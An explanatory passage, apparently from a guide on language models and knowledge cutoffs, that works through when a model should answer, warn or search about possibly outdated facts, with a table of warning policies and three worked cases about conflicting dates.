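If a wrong answer in a pub quiz loses as many points as a right one gains, the threshold for answering is 50%, so a 70% chance of naming the right prime minister is enough. The threshold rises to 90% in a formal letter if an error does nine times as much harm as the right name does good.

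### Confident errors and ignored warnings

A model doesn't have to choose between a bare answer and a refusal, since it can answer and add a warning. But warnings lose their value if they appear everywhere. Suppose users ask 900 questions about facts that are 99.9% likely to be current and 100 about facts that are 70% likely to be:

| Policy | Warnings | Outdated answers with a warning | Outdated answers without one |
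|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Always warn | 1,000 | 31 | 0 |
| Warn only on the less stable facts | 100 | 30 | 1 |

*Expected numbers, rounded.*

If the model always warns, only 3% of its warnings matter, and users will learn to skip them. The selective policy raises that share to 30%. It leaves one more outdated answer without a warning, but would still do better overall if users were even slightly more likely to act on the rarer warnings.

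A useful warning also includes what may have changed and when. "An election was due in October, after my information ends" gives the user something specific to look up, whereas "My information may be out of date" could be added to any answer. If the model can search, it should usually do so instead of giving a warning, since a search makes the user wait a few seconds and a warning leaves them to look up the answer.

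### Three short cases

Suppose the prompt gives the date as December 5, 2026, and the model's data ends in June 2026. A user asks for the capital and the prime minister of a country that has had no election since June. The model should name the capital without comment. At the rate in the table, there is about a 90% chance that the prime minister is the same, so the model should give the name and add "as of June 2026". If the user asks for the 2027 tax threshold and the model's data includes only the 2026 figure, the model should make that clear.

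Suppose the model from the first example, whose data ends in June 2025, is given no date, and a user asks the age of someone born on July 1, 1990. The person is 36 in 12 of the 18 months when the model is likely to be in use, 35 in four and 37 in two. A good answer is "probably 36, but I can't see today's date", followed by how to work out the exact age. If the model can run a command that reads the computer's clock, it should do so before answering.

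In the last case, the system prompt gives the same model the date July 26, 2024, the fallback in some Llama templates. The user pastes in an invoice dated November 12, 2026, payable within 30 days, and asks whether it is overdue. The stated date can't be right, because the model's training data runs almost a year past it. The invoice date is in the range the model should expect, so the model has no reason to call it fake, as Gemini 3 did with real news. But the invoice doesn't establish today's date, because people often ask about bills that have just arrived. The model should say that payment is due by December 12, 2026, mention that the date in its instructions seems wrong, and ask for today's date before it sends anyone a reminder.

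Some small models handle such a conflict badly. When Zahran and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B a 1963 date, one of its refusals included the words "as my knowledge stopped in 1963", so the model had treated the false date as its own cutoff.
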